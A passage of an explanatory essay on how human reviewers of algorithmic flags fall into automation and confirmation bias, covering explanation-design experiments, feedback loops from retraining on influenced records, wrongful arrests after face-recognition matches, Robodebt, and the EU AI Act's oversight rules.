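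In the claims example, an office whose reviewers accept half of the wrong flags records 245 honest claims as irregular. The classifier also missed 20 irregular claims, which the office records as in order because nobody checked them. A new classifier trained on these records would learn to flag people like the 245 honest claimants. The records would also make it look as if the old classifier had caught every irregular claim.

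A reviewer who accepts nearly everything does particular harm when an AI system learns from her responses. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) considers a clinician who accepts 95% of a system's recommendations without evaluating them. The system counts each acceptance as an endorsement, although it contains almost no information about whether the recommendation was good. If she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same 95% rate, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

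*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated what could happen if doctors trusted a model's wrong predictions. The researchers trained models to predict deaths using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation could change the record to a death, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and withdrawn treatment. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

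After each update, the researchers reset the model's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 20% of the patients recorded as survivors. But the records now listed some survivors as dead. When they tested a model on unaltered records, its real false-positive rate kept rising. In one test, a model they never updated did better than one they updated every year using the altered records.

The problem did not show up in a common measure of performance, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while flagging more and more of them. In effect, the model's criterion had fallen while its sensitivity had not changed, much like the reviewer's in the worked example.

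Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because the doctors in its main version believed every prediction. Errors grew more slowly when the researchers made the doctors trust only some. Retraining a model on data it has influenced can also do less harm in other settings. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), it can make the model more useful while also amplifying its biases. The amplification stays limited if the model's outputs remain consistently calibrated, meaning that they match how often things really occur.

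The best remedy in the simulation was to discard, before each update, every new case that the model had predicted to be positive, including those where it was right. This worked almost as well as removing only the false records, which nobody could do in practice. Discarding only the cases where the model was least confident worked worse than discarding positive cases at random.

A benefits office would find the same remedy difficult, because unflagged claims usually go through without review and nobody learns whether they were irregular. The office would have to send some unflagged claims to reviewers too, as DWP already does with requests for advances.

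## How the screen and the procedure favour confirming

Many review screens show more than a flag. Suppose the woman who moved to a new town applies to an office whose screen marks her request "high risk" and lists three reasons: a recent change of address, a low bank balance and an old address on a payslip. The reviewer can click "Confirm", which closes the case, or "Dismiss", which opens a box where the reviewer must write why the flag is wrong. Everything on the list is true, but the list and the buttons could both make a refusal more likely.

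### Reasons that all point the same way

Software can produce such a list by working out which features of a case raised its score most. If the screen leaves out the features that lowered the score, the list contains only support for the flag.

A reviewer who checks the list will nearly always find it accurate. But the classifier has already used these features, as in the earlier example of the new address, so she learns almost nothing new about the claim by finding them in the file. She may still feel that she has finished, because she has opened three documents and found what she expected in each. The landlord's letter isn't on the list, because the classifier never used it.

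*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of experiments on AI explanations, says that reasons like these may feed confirmation bias if they fit what a person already thinks. It adds that if they don't fit, the person often finds it easier to explain the difference away. Experience may not protect people. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that people may decide worse when an AI gives reasons than when it only makes a recommendation.

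### Highlights on a tray of chocolate

On an image, the explanation is often a mark around the suspicious spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports an eye-tracking study of how such marks affect where people look. In the first of two experiments at Dresden's technical university, 30 participants inspected photographs of a chocolate mould, a tray holding 81 bars. In two thirds of the photographs, one bar had a small fault, such as an air bubble or a hair. A message first stated whether a program had classified the mould as faulty, and the participant then had five seconds to decide. In one block of 90 moulds, a red box also marked the spot where the program had supposedly found the fault. The researchers used a fictitious program so that they could control its mistakes.

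Overall, the boxes made people faster and more accurate. People took 1.6 seconds with them and 1.9 without, and their error rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%, or from about 13 mistakes in 90 moulds to about 8. But they had the advantage of a program that was usually right. It called 60 of the 90 moulds faulty, and 51 of those were. The box was on the fault in 42 of the 60. In nine others it was on a sound bar while the fault was elsewhere, and the remaining nine moulds had no fault.

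When the box was in the wrong place, people did worse than with no box. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, though individuals differed a lot.

In these cases they wrongly passed a faulty mould, so they were rejecting a correct flag, not confirming it. Müller and colleagues had predicted that people would look inside the box, see good chocolate and conclude that the whole mould was fine. The experiment is therefore evidence that a highlight can make people stop searching early, but not that it makes them agree with the program.

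In a benefits office, ending the search early would probably lead to refusals more often, because a new address can look suspicious even when the claimant is honest. Müller and colleagues expected no extra errors from boxes on chocolate moulds without a fault, since nothing on a chocolate bar resembles a fault. In earlier experiments where harmless things did resemble the target, such as trees that observers could mistake for people, highlights led people to accept false alarms.

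Making the highlight clearer doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Müller and colleagues review, readers of medical images were better at finding tumours inside a full circle than inside a dashed one, but worse at finding tumours outside it.

### Showing the program's working, or only its confidence

An explanation can also contain evidence that the program is wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowed for conditions such as rain, and recommended one. Its advice was right 75% of the time.

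For half of the missions, students saw only how much weight the program gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw its calculations as bar charts, with a symbol for each condition they included. If the program had left out the rain, the rain symbol was on the map but not on the chart. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart contained a wrong number. Students could therefore have caught its mistakes by comparing the chart with the map.

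About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the program's advice was right that often. The first two columns below are for students who saw no confidence ratings, and the last two are for those who did.

| | Weights only | Full working | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
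|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion for accepting advice | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Students who saw the full working became better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, even though the screen now showed the evidence against it. Their higher sensitivity alone should have raised rejections of wrong advice by about six percentage points, but they also became more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong (a lower criterion), which cancelled most of that gain. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so we can't tell whether students never compared the chart with the map or compared them and missed the difference.

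Seeing the machine's working also doesn't always help. Tatasciore and colleagues found that it helped in their earlier experiments, but they cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The confidence ratings did not improve overall results, even though students used them. Students accepted more advice when the program was highly confident, whether the advice was right or wrong, and their sensitivity didn't change significantly. This is because a rating applies to a whole group of missions, while the program's working applies to the mission at hand and contains details that differ when the program has made a mistake. In each half of the experiment, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, and the rating could not help students find the five wrong ones.

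A rating can still be a good guide to how much evidence to require. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the formula gives a best criterion of about −0.2 for "somewhat confident" and −1.2 for "highly confident". So the students were right to accept highly confident advice more readily, and could have gone further. A benefits reviewer who sees a score of 0.81 could reasonably do the same, provided that about 81% of such flags are correct. But she can't tell from the score which documents to open.

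### Choosing not to see the explanation

Some offices show reviewers the explanation only if they ask for it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants. An AI gave one of two unemployed applicants a less than 10% chance of defaulting and the other a more than 90% chance. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the applicant it rated safer, or override it and fund both. Some participants earned a bonus that depended on repayment.

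In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the prediction, but also about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation when they knew it might involve race and gender. The gap nearly vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. In his registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), he proposed using odd and even phone numbers as those details.

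Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. Chan interprets the avoidance of this information as willful ignorance, meaning that people who stood to gain from following the AI preferred not to find out what it was doing.

This is related to confirmation bias but not the same. An explanation showing that the AI had counted race against an applicant gave people a reason to feel uncomfortable about following it, but not necessarily evidence that she was likely to repay. Benefits reviewers also don't receive a bonus that depends on the outcome, though an office that judged them by the money they saved would give them a similar motive.

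Chan's second experiment had no conflict over fairness and is closer to the review of flags. Participants judged a loan to a borrower who had a two-year gap in employment. An AI had labelled the loan high risk. Participants first stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate full-time. This should have made the explanation more valuable to them, because if the gap was the reason, the label rested on a misunderstanding. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided participants through the logic, and then by 23.7%.

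A reviewer could easily make the same mistake. If she has spoken to the landlord and knows that the woman's move was genuine, she should open the flag's explanation to see whether the flag was mainly about the move. If it was, the flag has an innocent cause and she can largely disregard it. But she may think the landlord has told her all she needs to know and leave the explanation unopened.

### One click to accept, a written reason to dismiss

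The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI less often when doing so takes extra effort. The experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* by Beck and colleagues, had more mixed results than that summary suggests.

Participants read greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. They could accept it with one click. Half of them could reject it without further work, while the other half had to enter the correct value to reject it. The researchers counted only the last seven screens, on which four of the figures were wrong.

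Participants who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and missed more of the wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Accuracy was about the same in both groups after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other differences. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without making them less accurate overall.

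Having to enter the correct value may also have helped, because someone who went back to the table to find it might have discovered that the AI's figure was right after all. A box for a written reason doesn't provide that safeguard, since a reviewer can write "no concerns" without ringing anyone.

Missed errors would also matter more in the claims example, where 73% of flags are wrong. Take a reviewer who has compared a claimant's documents and found a discrepancy, which leaves a 37% chance that the claim is irregular. If she thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should dismiss the flag. But if dismissing it means writing a justification, she may count that work as a cost too. She will then accept the flag when:

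chance that the flag is wrong < chance that it is right + cost of writing the reason

When a claim with a discrepancy has a 63% chance of coming from someone entitled to the money, she will still accept the flag if writing a reason to override it bothers her a little more than a quarter as much as making a mistake. Across the 670 flagged claims, she would then refuse all 389 with a discrepancy, including 245 from people entitled to the money. If she didn't have to write a reason, she would refuse none of the 389. She can act this way without believing the flags are right. And because she has to write a reason for every override but rarely hears about her mistakes, she may come to give the writing more weight than she would admit.

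Unequal effort could affect her search as well as her decision. One discrepancy is enough to justify clicking "Confirm", so she can stop looking once she finds it, but she must keep looking for a reason to write down if she wants to dismiss the flag. Having to explain a dismissal might instead encourage a reviewer to look for evidence against the flag. Beck and colleagues didn't record what people looked at. They leave open whether loan officers would reject fewer AI recommendations if rejecting one required extra paperwork.

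Professionals may be less affected than the online workers in this experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. It suggests that these workers had little incentive to check properly. Of seven studies in which specialists did work like their own, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none.

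But Beck and colleagues offered half their participants the chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so a larger one might have worked. Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Specialists would presumably have caught more of those.

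### When an explanation makes checking easier

There is a good case that explanations help reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer can't challenge a reason she can't see. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor knows at once that something has gone wrong. A reviewer who learns that a flag was based on another person's payslip can dismiss it in a minute.

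Fok and Weld accept that this happens but think it is uncommon, because programs often make bad decisions for plausible reasons. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out unaided. Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether it has a way through can take a long time, but if a program draws a path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall.

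To support this, the paper compares 29 tasks from earlier experiments. It classes five as tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the program did better than either people or the program alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a fraud detection task, people working with the program did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the program's recommendation and its confidence.

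The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the experiments' results were already public. Doing better than both the person and the program is also a demanding standard. Seeing the full working made students in the vehicle experiment more accurate, which is useful to an office whether or not they beat the program.

Even in a maze, checking the explanation may settle only one of the possible answers. A line that reaches the exit proves that there is a way through, but if the line crosses a wall, there may still be another route. Checking a misplaced box on the chocolate moulds had the same limitation. People could see that the box was wrong, but they often didn't search the other bars, which they had to do to find out whether the mould was faulty.

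Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to pick the exit with the shortest route from the start. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because people would have nothing to compare it with. Nobody had tested this, but it fits the finding that people ask better questions when they can see the alternative. A list of reasons for suspicion is like the single route, because a reviewer can confirm every item on it without asking how well the same facts fit an honest claim.

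The explanation for a flag therefore needs to help the reviewer judge whether the flag is right, not only be quick to check. She can confirm a change of address in seconds, but she will get almost the same result whether the flag is right or wrong. If the screen showed a mismatch between the claim and the employer's pay record, she might take longer to check it, but she would learn much more about whether to refuse the claim.

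## Flags in police and welfare work: experiments, failures and legal duties

Police use search programs to compare a fingerprint or a face with millions of stored ones. The program usually returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner or detective decides whether any of them is the right person. At most one candidate can be right, so nearly all the candidates police review are wrong, and some lists don't include the right person. Two groups of researchers have changed the results such a program appeared to give while keeping the prints or faces the same.

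### Fingerprint candidates in a different order

A fingerprint search puts the most similar prints at the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether this order influences experts. Their 23 examiners all did casework and were qualified to testify in court. They received the lists as part of their normal work and did not know they were in a study. Each examiner compared 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality with 10 or 20 candidates per mark, which made 55,200 comparisons across the group. Most lists had no match, as in ordinary casework. In the others, the researchers placed the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

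Examiners failed to identify the matching print 26.2% of the time when it was at the top of the list and 26.3% when it was at the bottom. The rates for positions in between were slightly higher, but the differences were not significant. Examiners did spend longer on the matching print when it was at the top than anywhere else, even though the times for the bottom position included the extra clicks needed to submit the list.

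Dror and Wertheim also found that in quick comparisons, examiners made more errors when the match was lower on the candidate list. They conclude that position influences errors when examiners hurry. Another possible explanation is that the prints differed in difficulty. If examiners usually take their time over the first candidate, the few they decide quickly are probably easy, while quick decisions lower down would include harder prints and so more mistakes.

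The examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases they had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, probably by a slip with the mouse, but the other 12 were also mostly near the top. The order may have misled them, but the system also puts the most similar prints at the top, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, all four false identifications were of prints listed above it. Dror and Wertheim attribute these to position, but the researchers had moved only the matching print, so similarity could still explain them.

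Changing the similarity scores had no effect on the examiners. The study therefore provides good evidence that examiners look longer at the candidate a program lists first, but much weaker evidence that this changes their verdicts. Looking longer at the first candidate may be sensible, because it is more likely to be the true match.

### Faces with a label attached

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs and asked them to rate how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. Every pair had each label in half of the booklets, so the labels contained no information. The researchers left out 33 people who misjudged pairs of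 well-known celebrities, and analysed the answers to 12 difficult pairs.

| Label on the pair | Same person, judged the same | Different people, judged the same | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A label saying "same person" made volunteers more inclined to see two faces as a match, whether or not they were. The effect was almost the same whether volunteers thought the label came from a human or a computer, although 18% said they did not trust other people to identify a face and only 8% said they did not trust computers to do it. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of a full step in the middle of the seven-point scale that volunteers used to answer. Averaged over all the answers, the shift was 0.39 of a step.

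Earlier researchers had suggested that labels draw people's attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues reject this because sensitivity did not fall significantly, and conclude that the labels changed the volunteers' criterion. But as with the word puzzles, the experiment can't separate a change of criterion from copying, which would produce nearly the same figures. If volunteers repeated the label on one pair in 15 and judged the rest as if there were no label, a "same person" label would lead them to see a match in 72% of the true pairs and 24% of the false ones. With a "different people" label, the figures would be 65% and 18%. All four are within about a percentage point of the observed results.

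It also couldn't reveal one-sided search, because both faces were in plain view. People who review a program's matches can err by overruling the program as well as by agreeing with it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* reports that people did better with a face-matching system than without it, but never as well as the system did alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

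### A suspect 300 miles away

Detectives can look for evidence beyond the two faces, so a police case can show more about how people search for it. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on the screen. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the grainy pictures through face recognition, which returned Robert Dillon as a 93% match. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Deputies arrested him in August 2024. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

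Dillon is suing the city and the officers. His lawyers include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out in detail what the police had and what they did with it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The 93% measured how similar the two pictures were, not the probability that Dillon was the man. A very similar face is also weaker evidence when it comes from a very large database. One database that the sheriff's office can search held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If one image in a million looked enough like the suspect to pass for him, that database would contain about 38 such images.

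According to the lawsuit, the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, made one check that could have counted against the match. He searched a database of licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the time of the incident. The lawyers say he left this contrary evidence out of his application for an arrest warrant. They say he also left out that the restaurant's manager knew the suspect as a regular customer, which Dillon was very unlikely to be because he lived five hours away.

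The suspect was collecting an order he had placed in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account name or payment details. Those could have identified him, and would have been a better test than another look at Dillon's face. The lawyers believe the police never asked for these details. The police also did not look for footage of the suspect's earlier visits.

If these allegations are right, O'Connell searched for contrary evidence at least once, found some and went ahead anyway. He may have explained the evidence away, for example by supposing that Dillon had travelled in someone else's car. Or he may have understood it and deliberately kept it from the judge, as the lawyers allege, which would not be confirmation bias.

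### Why a line-up may only repeat the match

The police also showed a photo line-up to a witness, who had not seen the incident, and the witness picked Dillon. A line-up held after a face recognition match is less independent as evidence than it looks, because the program selects people who resemble the suspect. An innocent person selected this way will probably look more like the suspect than anyone else in the line-up, so the witness can repeat the program's mistake.

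As an invented example, suppose a match leaves a 20% chance that the candidate is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty person 70% of the time. If police had found their suspect through, say, a fingerprint, the witness might pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time. A pick would then have a likelihood ratio of 7 and raise the probability of guilt to 64%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness picks 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability rises to 26%. A detective who gives both picks the same weight will be far too confident after a line-up with a lookalike.

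The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. This share doesn't show how often line-ups fail, because when a witness rejects a false match, police are less likely to make an arrest and the case is less likely to be counted.

In another of these cases, involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a 2025 face recognition search returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 86 days in jail. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the only other step anyone has identified was a photo line-up that investigators showed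 to the witness and his brother.

### Two more arrests

In August 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through a recognition system, which linked it to a police booking photo and a Facebook profile. Kilmer concluded that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but pictures in the court file show that Osorio had a different head shape, haircut, features and complexion, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial. In his criminal complaint, Kilmer stated that he had compared the booking photo with the video and that the men matched. He mentioned "investigative tools" but not face recognition.

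Kilmer's statement would look the same whether he compared the pictures and misread the contrary evidence, much as the volunteers did with labelled faces, or accepted the match without comparing them.

The third case began with bank thefts in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota, in 2025. A search using software from Clearview AI matched the photo on the thief's fake identity card to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes her claim that a Fargo detective got a warrant without checking the match against anything else. She spent more than five months in jail.

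Police in West Fargo had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which summarises a Fox News report. A false match doesn't always lead to an arrest, even when the resemblance is convincing. In March 2026, Fargo acknowledged errors in the investigation, though the police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition.

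Much of what follows comes from the lawsuits:

| | Dillon | Osorio | Lipps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 93% similarity to a man on restaurant video | Booking photo resembling a man at a bank | Woman resembling a photo on a fake identity card |
| Next step | Plate-reader search and photo line-up | Comparison of photo and video, by the detective's account | Application for a warrant |
| Contrary evidence | No sighting of his vehicles; suspect was a regular; he was at work | Different features; he was at work in Nebraska | Neck tattoo that the suspect lacked; financial and travel records |
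| Did police seek it? | Vehicles yes, order records apparently not | No sign that they checked his whereabouts | No, according to her lawyers |

In all three cases, ordinary records could have shown that the suspect was somewhere else. This is consistent with one-sided search, but police might check alibis just as poorly after an anonymous tip or a mistaken witness. We also hear about these investigations because the matches were wrong. If detectives do as little when a match is right, the suspect may plead guilty and nobody will examine how they found him. To show that the match caused the poor search, we would need similar cases in which the suspect's name came from another source.

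### When the match is right and the conclusion is wrong

A correct match can also mislead police. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes an undercover officer in an online child-protection operation who received photographs from a suspect. Face recognition correctly identified the man in them, a supermarket manager whom the article calls Nick, but someone else had taken the pictures from the internet to impersonate him. Police arrested Nick, and he and his family lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before the case collapsed.

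The face in the photographs was his, so a more careful comparison would not have helped him. The police needed to ask who had sent the photographs, but once they had a name, they seem to have assumed that the man pictured was the sender.

### Rules that name a lead but not the next step

Most of the police forces in these cases had rules against relying on a match. Under Florence's policy, face recognition could not establish probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule, but according to the ACLU, it gave officers no guidance on what to check before applying for a warrant. An officer could therefore follow up a match with a line-up and believe he had complied with the rule.

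After two wrongful arrests, Detroit changed its policy so that police make no arrests based on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that came from one. In one of the two cases, in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her photo from a line-up after a face search. In August 2025, a judge dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge said the officer had not immediately known of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

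If courts follow that reasoning and look mainly at what an officer knew, an officer who never looks for contrary evidence may be safer from a lawsuit than one who finds it and leaves it out. A judge in Osorio's case took a stricter view. In November 2026, he let the lawsuit against Kilmer go ahead and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true.

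### A welfare rule that made the claimant do the search

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, left people on benefits to prove that a flag was wrong, whereas in police work the state has to show probable cause. The government compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income claimants had declared each fortnight. A simple computer rule, not a trained classifier, flagged the differences. The benefits agency then asked people to explain them, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the system could spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculate a debt.

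Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though every declaration she made was true.

The contrary evidence was on her payslips and in her employer's payroll records. The agency had the power to ask employers for such records, and its staff had often done so before Robodebt, but under the scheme it expected claimants to find the evidence themselves. Many honest people no longer have payslips from five years ago, so a missing payslip is weak evidence that somebody owes money, but the scheme treated it as conclusive. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

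Even an official with no bias towards the flag would have raised the same debt by following the rule. Training staff to look for contrary evidence would have helped little unless the agency had also let them ring the employer and cancel the debt.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to interpret because it also involved human reviewers. The tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They may well have searched these applications for faults until they found one.

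But for years, the authority could also withdraw the entire allowance from parents who could not document all their childcare costs, and make them repay it. Even a fair-minded official who found a single missing receipt could ruin a family, so the number of ruined families doesn't measure how biased the officials were. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how officials treat the same files with and without a high score.

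### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that identify people by their faces or help authorities decide on welfare benefits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

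An organisation that uses face recognition to identify people remotely must also have at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority separately verify a match before acting on it. Police, border, migration and asylum work is exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The exemption could cover some of the searches most likely to put an innocent person in jail. Another article forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

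These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as face recognition and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The article doesn't mention confirmation bias. A reviewer who spends an hour looking for signs of fraud is not obviously relying too much on the system, so she might think the warning about over-reliance doesn't apply to her. Being aware of the problem may not help much anyway. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been clearly told to check every one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight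 can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

The duty to have two people verify a match also does not cover welfare. A benefits office could comply with Article 14 and still assign only one reviewer to each flag, or require claimants to prove their innocence.

### Is a second reviewer independent?

Two reviewers catch many more mistakes than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers accept half of the 490 wrong flags, or 245. If a second reviewer also had to agree, and her errors were unrelated to the first reviewer's, about 122 would get through.

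In practice, some wrong flags are more convincing than others. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of the wrong flags in the more convincing half and 10% of the rest. Each still accepts half of all the wrong flags, but about 201 now get past both reviewers. Adding the second reviewer doubles the work but stops only 44 mistakes, compared with 122 if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated.

Wrong face matches are likely to be convincing, since the program chose them for their resemblance. If both reviewers also see the program's verdict, it can push them in the same direction, as the labels did in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted the match has another reason to agree.

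In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. Dror and Wertheim point out that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that examiners could find such a similar one only because the system had searched tens of millions of prints. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's.

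Article 14 requires the two people to verify a match "separately", but it doesn't require either of them to judge the faces before seeing the program's answer (a blind review). According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically. Such a log can show that two people each entered a verification, but not whether they looked for different evidence, or for any evidence.

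A second reviewer can still be useful after seeing the same flag. West Fargo police had seen the match with Lipps when they declined to pursue her. They had asked what other evidence there was and found none, so they didn't need to decide that the faces were different.

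## Designs meant to bring out contrary evidence

Police in West Fargo looked for evidence beyond the face match with Lipps and went no further when they found none. Designers have tried to make this kind of check routine by changing what reviewers see, when they see it or what they must do before deciding. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides these remedies into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The second kind may do little to correct one-sided searching, because a reviewer can know that 73% of flags are wrong and still not think to call the landlord.

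### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that many decision aids should stop recommending an answer. In what he calls evaluative AI, a person picks a possible answer and the system lists the evidence for and against it. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights the three most likely of seven diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and place on the back as evidence for it, and features such as itchiness and an asymmetric shape as evidence against it. She can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

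Miller doesn't object to people starting with a hypothesis. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which the best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. A flag could serve as the first idea if the screen helped the reviewer test it.

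In a benefits office, such a screen would replace the "high risk" label with a choice between "irregular" and "in order", and show the reviewer the data supporting each. The woman's recent move and low bank balance would appear under "irregular", and a pay record that matches her claim under "in order".

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a display of this kind for house prices. They gave each piece of evidence a weight, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a claim, that would be:

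weight = ln(chance of the finding if the claim is irregular ÷ chance of it if the claim is in order)

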